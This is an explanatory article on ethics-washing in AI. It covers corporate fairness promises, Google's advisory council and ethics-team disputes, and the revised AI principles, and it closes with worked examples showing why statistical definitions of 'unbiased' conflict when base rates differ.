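# Ethics-washing in AI: can companies be held to their fairness and ethics promises?

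## What is ethics-washing?

IntelliVision, a Californian maker of facial recognition software, advertised its product as free of gender and racial bias. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, charged that the claim was false or that the company lacked evidence for it.

Ethics-washing means presenting a company or product as ethical without the conduct to match. In artificial intelligence (AI), companies do this mostly by talking about fairness, which roughly means that a system does not treat people worse because of their race, sex or some similar trait. They also talk about safety, trust and responsibility for the same purpose. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of the developer OpenAI, describes ethics-washing as turning ethics into a reputational asset when it ought to be a binding constraint. Such a company writes about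 ethics in values pages and principles documents, but decides what to build through its product roadmaps, release cycles and partnerships. This can happen even if the values page contains no false statements and the people who wrote it believe what it says.

Ethics-washing differs from greenwashing and AI washing. Greenwashing means making false, vague or unsupported claims of environmental benefit. AI washing means misstating whether, or how well, a product or firm uses AI, so it concerns capability rather than ethics. *AI-washing* (2025), a study of how consumers judge the practice, also counts understatement, as when a firm plays down its use of AI to escape criticism. A recruitment firm that sells a keyword filter as "AI screening" is AI washing. If it also claims, without ever having checked, that its screening treats all applicants equally, it is ethics-washing. An engineer could check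 the first claim by inspecting the software, but checking the second also requires some agreement on what "equally" means.

"Machinewashing" is the least settled of the three terms. *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing* (Seele and Schultz, 2022) defines it as a strategy of misleading behaviour, in words or actions, about ethical AI. This is nearly the same as ethics-washing, but it also includes covert lobbying and other efforts to head off stricter regulation. The paper notes that writers use machinewashing, AI washing, ethics washing and "ethics theater" more or less interchangeably, so it is worth checking what an author means before relying on a claim about any of them.

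### Where the word comes from

The "-washing" in all these terms goes back to a 1986 essay by Jay Westerveld, an environmentalist who was then a student. According to NRDC's *What Is Greenwashing?*, Westerveld had noticed that a hotel in Fiji asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the planet. Reusing towels does save water, but the hotel didn't mention that it would also save money on laundry. From the start, the word covered true statements that give a flattering picture, which are harder to police than plain falsehoods.

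Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, brought the idea into technology policy. A footnote in the essay credits the word "ethics-washing" to Chris Marsden, an internet law scholar, speaking at a conference in Cambridge in May 2018. (Seele and Schultz credit Wagner with coining "machinewashing", but that word does not appear in his essay.) Wagner's contribution was to argue that companies and governments turn to "ethics" as the soft option when they are unable or unwilling to regulate.

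One of Wagner's examples is a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and the speaker blamed the British government for this. His other example is the European Commission, which planned to write AI ethics guidelines "on the basis of" the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why it didn't simply apply the Charter. Once a right becomes an ethical guideline, a person whose right has been violated has no legal recourse.

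Wagner did not want to throw ethics out, and he proposed six minimum criteria for telling a "thick" approach from a "thin" one:

- early and regular engagement with everyone affected
- a mechanism for independent outside oversight
- transparent procedures that explain why decisions were taken
- a stable list of standards, with a plausible justification for choosing those values over others
- no use of ethics as a substitute for fundamental or human rights
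- a clear statement of how the commitments relate to existing law, and of what happens when the two conflict

These tests cover how an organisation makes and explains its decisions. A company could pass most of them and still sell a biased product, and the list includes no consequences for failing.

The Commission's guidelines appeared in April 2019 and drew a complaint from Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and one of the 52 members of the group that drafted them. Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines* reports that 23 members came from companies such as Nokia, Google and IBM, and that lobbying associations brought the industry total to 26. Four were experts in ethics. Metzinger and a colleague from the retailer Zalando were asked to define "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included autonomous weapons research, the scoring of citizens and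 the automated identification of people by their faces. Industry members pressed to remove the term, and the published text uses "concerns" and "tensions" instead.

Metzinger used the term "ethics washing" for companies joining ethical debates to postpone or prevent regulation. As long as the debate continues, they can operate without a law that might disrupt their business. In the op-ed excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he described ethics debates as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". He also called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject.

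He took part in the events he describes, and industry capture alone does not explain every part of the story. A section on long-term risks was also removed, and according to Klöver and Fanta, the pressure there came from two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, who threatened to withdraw if it stayed. The EU did pass a binding AI Act in 2024, five years after the guidelines. That gap is consistent with a delaying tactic, but laws of that size also tend to take about that long.

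By 2020, accusations of ethics-washing were common enough to draw criticism. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) accepted that technology companies used "ethics" to support deregulation and self-regulation. But she argued that their opponents were wrong to treat moral philosophy as only a communications strategy, or to equate it with the ethics boards and self-governance schemes that companies set up. She called this mistake ethics bashing. Bietti sees ethics as a mode of inquiry that can be used to scrutinize those schemes. Employing ethicists or publishing principles is therefore not evidence of ethics-washing. Anyone making the charge has to show a gap between what the company says and what it does.

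Two years later, Seele and Schultz systematically compared machinewashing with greenwashing. They applied concepts from the established research on green claims to AI and found that most carried over. Both practices involve choices about what to disclose, and both are assumed to be deliberate and to benefit the firm at society's expense. But Seele and Schultz warn against treating machinewashing as a digital version of greenwashing, partly because the misleading information can be in the algorithm itself as well as in words and pictures about it. Their paper is conceptual, and the assumption that the conduct is deliberate comes from the literature they reviewed. Among the definitions they collected, one from a 2019 *Boston Globe* article by Obradovich and others best describes the difficulty, much of which lies in verification: "the surface illusion of positive change without the verifiable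 reality".

### Three kinds of statement

Whether anyone can hold a company to its words depends a good deal on what sort of words they are.

A **product claim** is a testable statement about a system, for example that a face-matching program "performs with zero racial bias". An outsider with access to the program can run it on photographs of people from different groups and compare the error rates. Because the claim is factual, advertising law can treat it like a claim about fuel consumption or battery life. In the United States, an advertiser must have evidence for a factual claim before making it, a requirement known as substantiation. A regulator can therefore win by showing that the company had no adequate grounds for the claim, without having to establish how biased the program is.

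"We test every model for bias before release" is a **process promise**, a statement of what a company will do. Examining the model cannot show whether the company kept this promise, because a biased model may have been tested and a fair one may not have been. The evidence is in the company's own records, which outsiders rarely see without a lawsuit, an investigation or a leak. Even if the company later breaks the promise, that does not by itself show that it lied when it made it. Depending on the legal route, a court may consider whether the company meant the promise at the time, whether the promise was part of a contract, or whether customers would have read it as a description of what the company already did.

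A **statement of values** is a general declaration of principle, such as "we believe AI should be fair". Lawyers call such statements puffery, meaning praise or aspiration too vague for the law to treat as a factual claim. Courts reason that sensible buyers do not rely on puffery, so it cannot have misled them.

Whether a statement is puffery can depend on where it appears. "Fairness is at the heart of everything we build" is puffery on a recruitment poster, but on a sales page, beside a table of accuracy figures, it may lead a buyer to believe that someone has measured the product's fairness. That would be an implied claim, a message that reasonable people take from a statement even though it isn't stated outright, and the law can hold a company to it.

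Still, vague statements are generally safer for a company to make, which makes ethics-washing harder to police. A regulator can check a company's published error rates but not its stated beliefs, and the values pages and principles documents that *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* describes consist largely of beliefs.

### The proposal to police AI promises like green claims

One suggested remedy is to treat promises about AI the way environmental promises are treated. It comes from *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024), a study of how people build datasets, the collections of text, images or other data used to train or test AI systems. The researchers interviewed 30 people between November 2023 and March 2024, each of whom had put together at least one dataset intended to be fair. The interviews were mostly about practical obstacles,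 such as finding annotators from enough different backgrounds, paying them properly and staying within privacy law.

Participants described ethics-washing as a problem of organisations. One called the language of fairness "simply external lip service" that gave way to economic and other imperatives. Another spoke of big companies doing "responsible AI shenanigans" for marketing until "a new shiny thing comes down the road". The same person described struggling with clients who saw no reason to care how a model performed for the last one per cent of their customers. Zhao and colleagues say that where fairness is valued mainly for its marketing appeal, it does not get money or staff.

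This evidence is suggestive but fairly thin. Of the 30 participants, 23 worked at universities and only four in industry. The "lip service" remark came from an academic and the "shenanigans" one from someone in industry. The paper quotes only these two in its passage on ethics-washing and gives no count of how many others agreed. The interviews show how corporate fairness talk looks to some specialists who do the underlying work, but not how common ethics-washing is.

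Zhao and colleagues make the proposal in four sentences in an appendix. After reporting their participants' disillusionment, they recommend institutional efforts to "keep organizations liable for the ethical AI promises that they ...". They call for watchdog organisations to monitor for ethics-washing, alongside individual researchers and journalists, and say the idea draws on the existing monitoring of companies for greenwashing.

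The four sentences do not specify a law or regulator, a standard for what counts as a broken promise, or a penalty. They do not distinguish a claim about a product from a declaration of belief. They also leave open who would pay the watchdogs and how the watchdogs would see inside a company. Even "liable" is unclear, since in law it means owing a remedy or facing a sanction, while in ordinary speech it may mean little more than answerable. For the comparison with greenwashing, the appendix cites a 2020 review of that practice's concepts and forms, not of whether monitoring changes what companies do. These gaps are not a serious fault in a paper about datasets, whose recommendations Zhao and colleagues offer as examples. But the idea needs much more detail before anyone can judge whether it would work.

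The appendix presents the recommendation as an echo of an earlier paper, but the earlier recommendation was milder. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners from 13 companies between July and September 2023 about what had led their employers to spend more on responsible AI. They concluded that companies often have more reason to ethics-wash than to do substantive ethics work. They recommended that experts work with journalists to make sense of easily made ethics statements and hold companies publicly accountable, and they called for measurements that are harder to game. They did not recommend making companies legally liable for their promises, which Zhao and colleagues added.

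The earlier study is better evidence of companies' motives because its participants could influence or observe how their companies set priorities. However, the sample was small, the researchers recruited partly through their own networks, and two of the three researchers worked for a company in the responsible AI business. The participants mostly described neglect. Wang and colleagues found that companies rarely oppose responsible AI but put other demands on time and money first. This fits poorly with the assumption, which Seele and Schultz carried over from greenwashing, that ethics-washing is deliberate. It also matters for the remedy, because a rule that required proof of intent to deceive would miss a company that meant what it said but never funded the work.

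The interviews give the proposal some support. Every participant named fear of bad publicity as a motive, and nearly all named legal compliance. One doubted that any company would care much about fairness "until it starts hurting their wallets". Another pointed out that competition between companies to look responsible achieves little because nobody can call a company out for doing too little when "no one agrees on what's enough". A watchdog would face the same problem unless someone first settled the standard.

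One participant in Wang and colleagues' study worked for a company that was doing real work on responsible AI but kept quiet about it, for fear that any public claim would invite criticism. Wang and colleagues therefore wanted companies not to be rewarded for empty statements, or unduly punished for publicising honest efforts that fail. Some companies likewise say less about their environmental performance to avoid scrutiny or liability, a practice common enough to have a name, greenhushing.

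## How do companies use fairness and ethics language as public relations?

Companies can use ethics language in published principles, advisory boards, ethics teams, research funding and lobbying, any of which can be sincere. Most of the best-documented cases come from Google, whose employees have protested publicly more than once. The cases therefore show how each method works but can't establish which company relies on it most.

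### Principles pages

According to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a statement by a US privacy group, Google developed its 2018 AI Principles after an outcry over Project Maven, its contract with the Department of Defense. Google did not renew the contract, and it promised not to develop weapons, certain surveillance systems or technologies that undermine human rights. So the principles began as a response to bad publicity, but they contained some definite promises, and the company also gave up business.

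Other parts of Google's AI principles committed it to much less. *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reprints the principle "Be socially beneficial". Under this principle, Google considers "a broad range of social and economic factors" and goes ahead where "we believe" the benefits justify it, so Google itself decides whether it has kept the promise. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, the philosopher Evan Selinger objected that the principles were flexible enough that Google would not have to compromise on long-term growth, and that they lacked well-defined means of enforcement.

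OpenAI rarely uses the word "ethics". *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, a University of Illinois study, examined 424 articles that the company published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 (3.8%) used "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced the hiring of a compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber contained the word. In 2024 the articles mentioned "ethics" 7 times, "risk" 386 times and "safe" or "safety" 687 times. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only 7 of them mentioned ethics in the text. Its research publications used the word more often (31 of 180), and two of the three that used it most had outside co-authors.

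The researchers conclude that OpenAI engages in significant ethics-washing, but word counts cannot establish that. Ethics-washing requires a gap between words and conduct, and the researchers measured only words. They also used raw totals, so some of the rise in "safety" may be due to the company publishing more. Some words have technical meanings that distort the counts. "Policy" peaked in 2017 and 2018 because in one branch of machine learning it means the rule by which a system chooses its actions. The study does show that OpenAI favors the words "safety" and "risk" over "ethics". An outsider checking OpenAI's promises will find few under "ethics" and would do better to look under the other two terms, where the researchers found more about technical hazards and compliance than about justice.

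### Advisory boards

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC). Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, named eight members, who would meet four times that year to consider some of the company's hardest questions, including facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition for her removal amid an outcry over her views on gay and transgender people, immigrants and the environment. On 4 April, Google closed the council, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

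The petition was about who sat on the council, but critics also objected to its design. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) point out in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* that the members were unpaid, would meet rarely and could only make recommendations, which Google's developers were free to ignore. Several experts in MIT Technology Review's article had similar concerns. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness wanted a board with authority to say no to projects. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute wanted companies to publish how they choose members and what the board may do. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could change how a company builds products, though she also called the council a great missed opportunity.

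An article for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2019), by a writer who knew people at Google, defended the company's advisory council. It said Google wanted the council to "stress test" a policy it had already drafted, and had looked for members who would be forceful and critical but would also listen and change their minds. The writer argued that companies must obey the law when it comes but can't just wait for it. Testing a draft policy is a reasonable use for an advisory board, but Google had presented this one as part of putting its principles into practice, and a board that only advises cannot hold a company to a promise.

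### Ethics teams without power

Google also employed ethics researchers. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led the team. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), others in the field envied the team for its critical work, which often challenged mainstream practice. In late 2020 Gebru and five co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. They warned of energy costs, racist and sexist language in the training data, and datasets too large to document.

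Google used such models in its search engine. *Timnit Gebru's ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics* (Schwab, 2021) reports that the company wanted the paper retracted or Google employees' names removed from it, and that Gebru refused. On 2 December she announced that Google had forced her out.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, gave a different account. He told staff that the paper ignored too much relevant research, that the authors had allowed only a day for internal review, and that Gebru had said she would resign unless Google met certain conditions. Gebru said she had asked to negotiate a leaving date. The paper cited 128 works, and another Google researcher, Nicolas Le Roux, wrote that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. These details suggest that Google held this paper to an unusual standard,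 but they do not settle whether Gebru resigned or Google fired her. By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees had signed a petition in protest, according to MIT Technology Review (2020), which also published Gebru's account.

Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021. *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) reports that she had used software to search emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Google said that she had removed confidential documents and other employees' private data. The same day, the company told staff that it had finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit, but *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (Axios, 2021) noted that it did not release the findings. Google had just put several ethics teams under one executive, Marian Croak, and its chief executive promised to grade executives on whether they met workforce diversity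 goals. Samy Bengio, who had managed Gebru and Mitchell, resigned that April, according to *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021).

Neither departure proves that Google's fairness work was a sham. The team published serious research, and a team that existed only for show would probably not have clashed with management. But it lacked protection when its findings concerned a core product.

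Less prominent staff describe a quieter version of the same problem. Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026), in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, analysed interviews with AI and software engineers at start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities. They used grounded theory, in which researchers build their categories from the transcripts instead of testing a hypothesis they fixed in advance. The category that fitted every participant was "ethical awareness without ethical agency". The engineers saw the harms and cared about them, but could not change the outcome, for five reasons:

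- Responsibility is split up, and many engineers work far from the people who use the system.
- Tools and checkboxes take the place of ethical judgement.
- Managers reward speed over rigour.
- Commercial pressure wears down ethical motivation over time.
- Companies ask engineers to make ethical judgements for which they have no training.

One interview participant thought all the concerns were valid but said "none of them get raised". According to Vlasceanu in the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), engineers don't raise them because doing so hurts them professionally. Interviews can't show how common this is, and the researchers plan a larger survey to test their findings. But the explanation fits what Wang and colleagues heard from practitioners in 2023. If it is right, more ethics training would change little, because these engineers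 already know what is wrong.

Companies may also be hiring fewer people to ask ethical questions. All Tech Is Human's *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* reports that roles such as AI ethicist, algorithmic auditor and diversity specialist fell from 58% of responsible-technology jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical roles in compliance and regulation grew to 66%. These figures are shares of a loosely defined category, so they do not show how many ethicists lost their jobs.

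### Research funding and lobbying

The influence of research money is harder to document, because funders can have an effect without attaching written conditions. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and one of Gebru's co-authors, told MIT Technology Review that having so many leading AI ethics experts at large technology companies, where the money is, had been "beneficial in many ways", but she thought it had left the field with poor incentives. Bender, who has tenure, spoke openly but asked the magazine not to name her co-authors at Google, for fear of repercussions.

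Companies also fund campaign and community groups, and can withdraw the money. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, compared lists of the organisations that Google's US government affairs and public policy division funds. Entrepreneur India's *Google Quietly Removes Dozens of DEI-Focused Groups from Funding List* (2025) reports that 214 names had gone from the 2024 list, including dozens of groups focused on diversity. Since the division deals with governments, Google presumably sees these grants as partly political. The list does not show that any group changed its position to win or keep the money.

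Companies can also use ethics language to argue against regulation. A company with principles and a review process can say that it already governs itself, and that a law would be slower and clumsier. In one well-documented example, industry members helping to draft the EU's 2019 guidelines softened the standard by pressing to remove the term "red lines". Motives are difficult to prove, though, because a company that sincerely prefers self-regulation will say much the same thing as one that is stalling. One useful check is whether the company would support a binding version of the standard it says it already meets.

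### Promises reworded or dropped

On 4 February 2025, Google removed its nearly seven-year-old promise not to build weapons. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) describes screenshots of the old page, which had a section headed "AI applications we will not pursue". The section ruled out weapons and other technologies likely to cause overall harm, as well as surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". According to Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025), the new page instead promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". Because Google decides what oversight is appropriate, it is hard to think of a contract that would break the new promise, whereas a contract to build a weapon would plainly have broken the old one.

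On the same day, Google published a blog post that used ethical language to help justify dropping an ethical promise. It argued that democracies should lead in AI development, "guided by core values like freedom, equality" and others. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the company's chief executive had attended Donald Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier, though the timing alone does not show why Google made the change.

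Other edits were less public. Digital Watch's *Google revises AI team's mission statement, removing equity focus* reports that in March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed new wording on the web page of the Google team that researches AI safety and bias. According to Greenberg's *Google Scraps DEI Language from Responsible AI Page*, Google had removed the terms "marginalized communities", "underrepresented groups", "diverse" and "equity". It had replaced some of them with vaguer words such as "varied".

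The month before, its parent company Alphabet had dropped a sentence from its annual report about making diversity, equity and inclusion "part of everything we do". The sentence had appeared in every report from 2021 to 2024 (Carrier Management, 2025). It was about the workforce, not the fairness of products, but it dated from 2021, the year Google began grading executives on diversity after the dispute with Gebru.

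Google (2025) summed up the new principles as "bold innovation, responsible development, and collaborative progress". A year later, Google (2026) said it had updated them "to reflect our latest understanding of the opportunities and risks". The 2026 report also called them "north star standards", a phrase that PC Gamer's *The AI era is no longer a distant promise* highlighted. The phrase implies that the standards are fixed, but Google had changed them the year before.

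If a company intends to do military work, openly deleting its promise not to do so brings its words closer to its conduct, so the deletion is not ethics-washing. It is still a problem for anyone who relied on the promise, because a company can withdraw a voluntary promise at any time if it has no end date and no penalty.

### Do customers punish false claims?

Customers could in principle punish a company that misleads them. *AI-washing* provides some experimental evidence, though on claims about using AI and not on claims about fairness. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla recruited 401 people in the United States and asked each to imagine shopping for health insurance. A fictitious insurer claimed either that it used AI or that it did not. Participants then read that they had fallen ill, that the insurer covered less than they expected, and that it had, or had not, used AI to calculate the amount.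 Their average attitude to the company, on a scale from 1 (worst) to 7 (best), was as follows:

| | Said it used AI | Said it did not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI | 2.49 (honest) | 2.12 (false denial) |
| Did not use AI | 2.44 (false boast) | 3.39 (honest) |

The company that falsely denied using AI scored well below the one that honestly said it used none, and participants felt more betrayed by it. The company that falsely boasted of using AI scored about the same as the one that honestly said it used AI. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla infer that consumers resent hidden AI but tolerate exaggeration, perhaps because they have come to expect it.

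The averages allow another reading, because each of these comparisons changes both whether the company lied and whether AI calculated the cover. Suppose people dislike lying and the use of AI about equally, by roughly 0.6 points each. A company that falsely denies using AI then loses about 1.3 points in all. A company that falsely boasts of using AI loses points only for the lie, so it scores about the same as a company that uses AI and says so. The averages in the table fit this reading, in which customers do punish the false boast.

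Neither reading has much bearing on fairness claims, because the participants learned the truth on the next screen, whereas customers can seldom find out whether a system treats groups equally. Often the customer is not the person at risk either. If an employer buys biased screening software, the bias harms the applicants.

### Telling a serious commitment from a symbolic one

Sociologists call it decoupling when an organisation keeps a formal structure separate from its daily work. In the classic account, a 1977 paper, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt departments and procedures because outsiders expect them, then separate them from the real work to avoid disrupting it.

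For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 ethics workers and observed industry workshops and training programmes. They found decoupling, a gap between stated policy and actual practice, in technology companies. Companies prioritised product launches, managers rewarded what they could measure, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics workers depended on. People who raised problems took a personal risk.

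Decoupling can happen without deceit. An executive may approve principles they believe in, and a manager who has never read them may ship a product without review. It can also happen when everyone follows the policy, because staff may fill in every form without making the product any fairer. This is roughly what the engineers in the Manchester study meant by checkboxes.

From outside, a decoupled ethics programme looks much like a working one. Economists approach this kind of problem with costly signals, an idea Michael Spence set out in 1973 to explain why employers value degrees. Suppose a reputation for ethics is worth *B* to a company, and sending some signal of commitment costs a serious company *S* and an unserious one *U*. Readers can use the signal to tell the two apart only if *S* < *B* < *U*, because then only the serious company gains by sending it. A principles page costs either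 company almost nothing, so both publish one and readers learn little from it.

An ethics office with a veto is better evidence of sincerity, because it can block products that an insincere company wants to sell, whereas a sincere company would have wanted to stop those launches anyway. This difference matters more than how much a company gives up in total. A large research grant can be a poor signal because it costs a rich company the same whether or not it is sincere. Letting ethics staff publish without permission is a better signal, since it is riskier for a company with something to hide. Even a good signal goes out of date. Google made a real sacrifice when it gave up Project Maven, but it later dropped the promise.

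Biddle and colleagues offer a detailed test for ethics offices, by which they mean any unit that works with other departments to bring a company's AI into line with ethical values. They judge by behaviour and set intentions aside, because outsiders can observe only behaviour. In their terms an office is symbolic if it advertises itself as promoting ethics but does not do so. To be more than symbolic it needs power, meaning the ability to make other departments do what they would not otherwise have done. They take their account of power from a 1971 theory of organisations by Hickson and others, under which a unit must meet all of these conditions:

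- It copes with uncertainty that matters to the company, for instance about how a system will affect people or how regulators will react.
- The company cannot easily replace it, because its members combine knowledge of ethics and AI with an ability to work with engineers.
- It is central, so its work connects with that of other units and the company's main business would quickly suffer if it stopped.

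An investigator can check these conditions by asking whether the office gives developers specific requirements or only general principles, whether projects need its approval, whether it has ever refused that approval, and whether other departments obey it. Biddle and colleagues would also ask about its budget, its size compared with the development teams, who can dismiss its members, and whether current and former employees may criticise the company freely. Refusals are probably the most telling, because an office that has never stopped or changed anything has not shown that it has power.

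By this test, ATEAC was symbolic because it could not constrain Google's developers and closing it did not disrupt their work. Gebru and Mitchell's team is harder to classify. Its members had rare expertise, but Google kept building language models after losing both leaders within three months.

The test also covers silence. Biddle and colleagues argue that a company that advertises its ethics is obliged to answer critical questions about them, and that refusing or replying with marketing material is a reason to suspect ethics-washing. They accept that this suspicion can be wrong, for example if lawyers had told the company to say nothing. They leave open what to conclude about a company that makes no ethical claims. This gives companies a reason not to make any, much as greenhushing firms keep quiet about their environmental practices.

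A company that passes the test may still be ethics-washing. Biddle and colleagues note that a powerful office may be too small for the organisation, that managers may bypass it to meet a deadline, and that executives may use it to cover up misconduct. The test is also fairly easy to pass, even for a weak office, because under the theory they adopt a unit has power if it meets each condition to any degree above zero. The best evidence is inside the company, and although an outsider can often read an office's charter, they will rarely see a list of the projects it turned down.

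### The case against dismissing it all

None of this justifies dismissing corporate ethics as mere show. Bietti's reply to "ethics bashing" applies here, because a critic who calls a hiring system unfair is making a moral argument and has to say what is unfair about it. Companies need people who can make such arguments to take part in design decisions. Biddle and colleagues accept that even a powerless ethics office may have careful people who give good advice, and that its posters might lead a researcher to consider a harm she would otherwise have missed. Caroline Jay, who supervised the Manchester interviews, described the findings as "not a story about bad companies or bad engineers".

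*Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"* (Bender and Muldowney, 2026) argues that people who admit the harms of AI but leave room for its "responsible" use hold an untenable position and end up "carrying water" for the companies that sell it. The paper is about users and commentators, but its argument also applies to ethics teams, whose work can make a harmful product look acceptable. Bender and Muldowney suggest that people stop treating "AI" as one thing and ask what need each tool meets and what evidence shows that it works as advertised. These are good questions, and an ethics team with access to the system is often better placed than outsiders to answer them.

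Public promises, even insincere ones, can also have practical value because they give insiders leverage. An engineer who objects to a release can quote the company's principles, which turns a personal complaint into a question about whether the company meant what it published. Managers must then change course, explain the exception or look like hypocrites. Outsiders can add to the pressure. Biddle and colleagues argue that journalists and researchers who investigate a company's ethical claims help create the conditions in which its ethics office can gain real power.

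Google's history gives mixed support to the idea that written ethics promises give employees leverage. Protest in 2018 led the company to leave Project Maven and write its AI principles, but this shows that employees had leverage before the promise existed. Another protest helped end ATEAC, Google's AI ethics council, in nine days, but the 2,600 signatures supporting Timnit Gebru did not get her reinstated. In all these cases large numbers of people acted together, whereas an engineer who speaks up alone faces the consequences alone. Employees can also hold a company to a promise only while it remains in place, and since February 2025 Google has had no promise against weapons work for them to cite.

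## What does "unbiased AI" mean, and can it be proved?

Even if a company never withdraws its promise that "our AI is unbiased", the promise is hard to enforce because people disagree about what would break it. "Unbiased" has several common meanings, and a system that is unbiased in one sense is often biased in another. A company can prove a narrow claim, such as that a tool's error rates for men and women differed by less than three percentage points on a particular test, but it cannot prove that the tool is unbiased in every sense, and for most tools that claim would be false.

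### Three statistical meanings

Suppose an employer uses a tool to screen 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. In group A 500 people are qualified, and in group B 200 are. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the groups' base rates. A base rate is the share of a group that truly has the property a system tries to predict. The tool accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones, whichever group they belong to:

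| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and accepted (true positives, TP) | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified but accepted (false positives, FP) | 50 | 80 |
| Qualified but rejected (false negatives, FN) | 100 | 40 |
| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives, TN) | 450 | 720 |

The usual measures of fairness all come from these counts:

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
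| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all applicants | 45% | 24% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 10% |
| False-negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 89% | 67% |

If "unbiased" means equal selection rates, the tool fails, because group B's rate is 53% of group A's. US employment regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's as evidence of adverse impact (*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, 2026).

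If "unbiased" means equal error rates, the tool is unbiased. In both groups, it rejects 20% of qualified applicants and accepts 10% of unqualified ones.

If "unbiased" means equal predictive value, the tool fails again. Of the people it accepts, 89% are qualified in group A but 67% in group B. An employer who noticed this would have reason to trust the tool's choices from group B less, which would hurt the 160 qualified people it accepted from that group.

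So the vendor could advertise this tool as unbiased and a critic could call it biased, and both would have their numbers right.

### Why the meanings conflict

A better tool would not necessarily settle the argument. Write *p* for a group's base rate, *n* for its size and TPR for the true-positive rate, which is 1 − FNR. Then TP = TPR × *p* × *n*, and FP = FPR × (1 − *p*) × *n*. The definition of PPV also gives FP / TP = (1 − PPV) / PPV. Putting these together produces a formula that holds for any yes-or-no tool:

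FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A this is 1 × 1/8 × 0.8 = 0.1, and for group B it is 1/4 × 1/2 × 0.8 = 0.1. Now suppose two groups have the same FPR, TPR and PPV. Every term except *p*/(1 − *p*) is then equal, so *p*/(1 − *p*) must be equal too, which means the groups have the same base rate. If their base rates differ, at least one of FPR, TPR and PPV must also differ.

In the example, the vendor could raise group B's predictive value to 89% and still accept 80% of the group's qualified applicants, but only by cutting the group's false-positive rate to 2.5%. An unqualified applicant from group A would then be four times as likely to be accepted as one from group B, and group B's selection rate would fall to 18%.

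Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this formula to show that equal predictive value and equal error rates are incompatible when base rates differ. There is an exception for a tool that never accepts an unqualified person. Its FPR is zero and its PPV is 100% in both groups, so the formula holds whatever the base rates are, even if the tool wrongly rejects some qualified people. (A tool that never accepts a qualified person also escapes, but nobody would buy it.)

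*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for tools that estimate the probability that a person has some property. The first requirement is calibration, which means that among people given a score of 30%, about 30% in each group have the property. The second is that average scores are equal across groups, both among people who have the property and among those who don't. A tool can meet all these conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The theorem also applies to human decision-makers, so an employer cannot avoid the problem by replacing the tool with recruiters.

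Equal selection rates also usually conflict with equal error rates. A group with base rate *p* has a selection rate of *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR. When error rates are equal, the gap in selection rates is the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR), which in the example is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percentage points. The gap disappears only if the base rates match or if the tool accepts qualified and unqualified people equally often, as a lottery would. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, recommends checking base rates before relying on equal selection rates.

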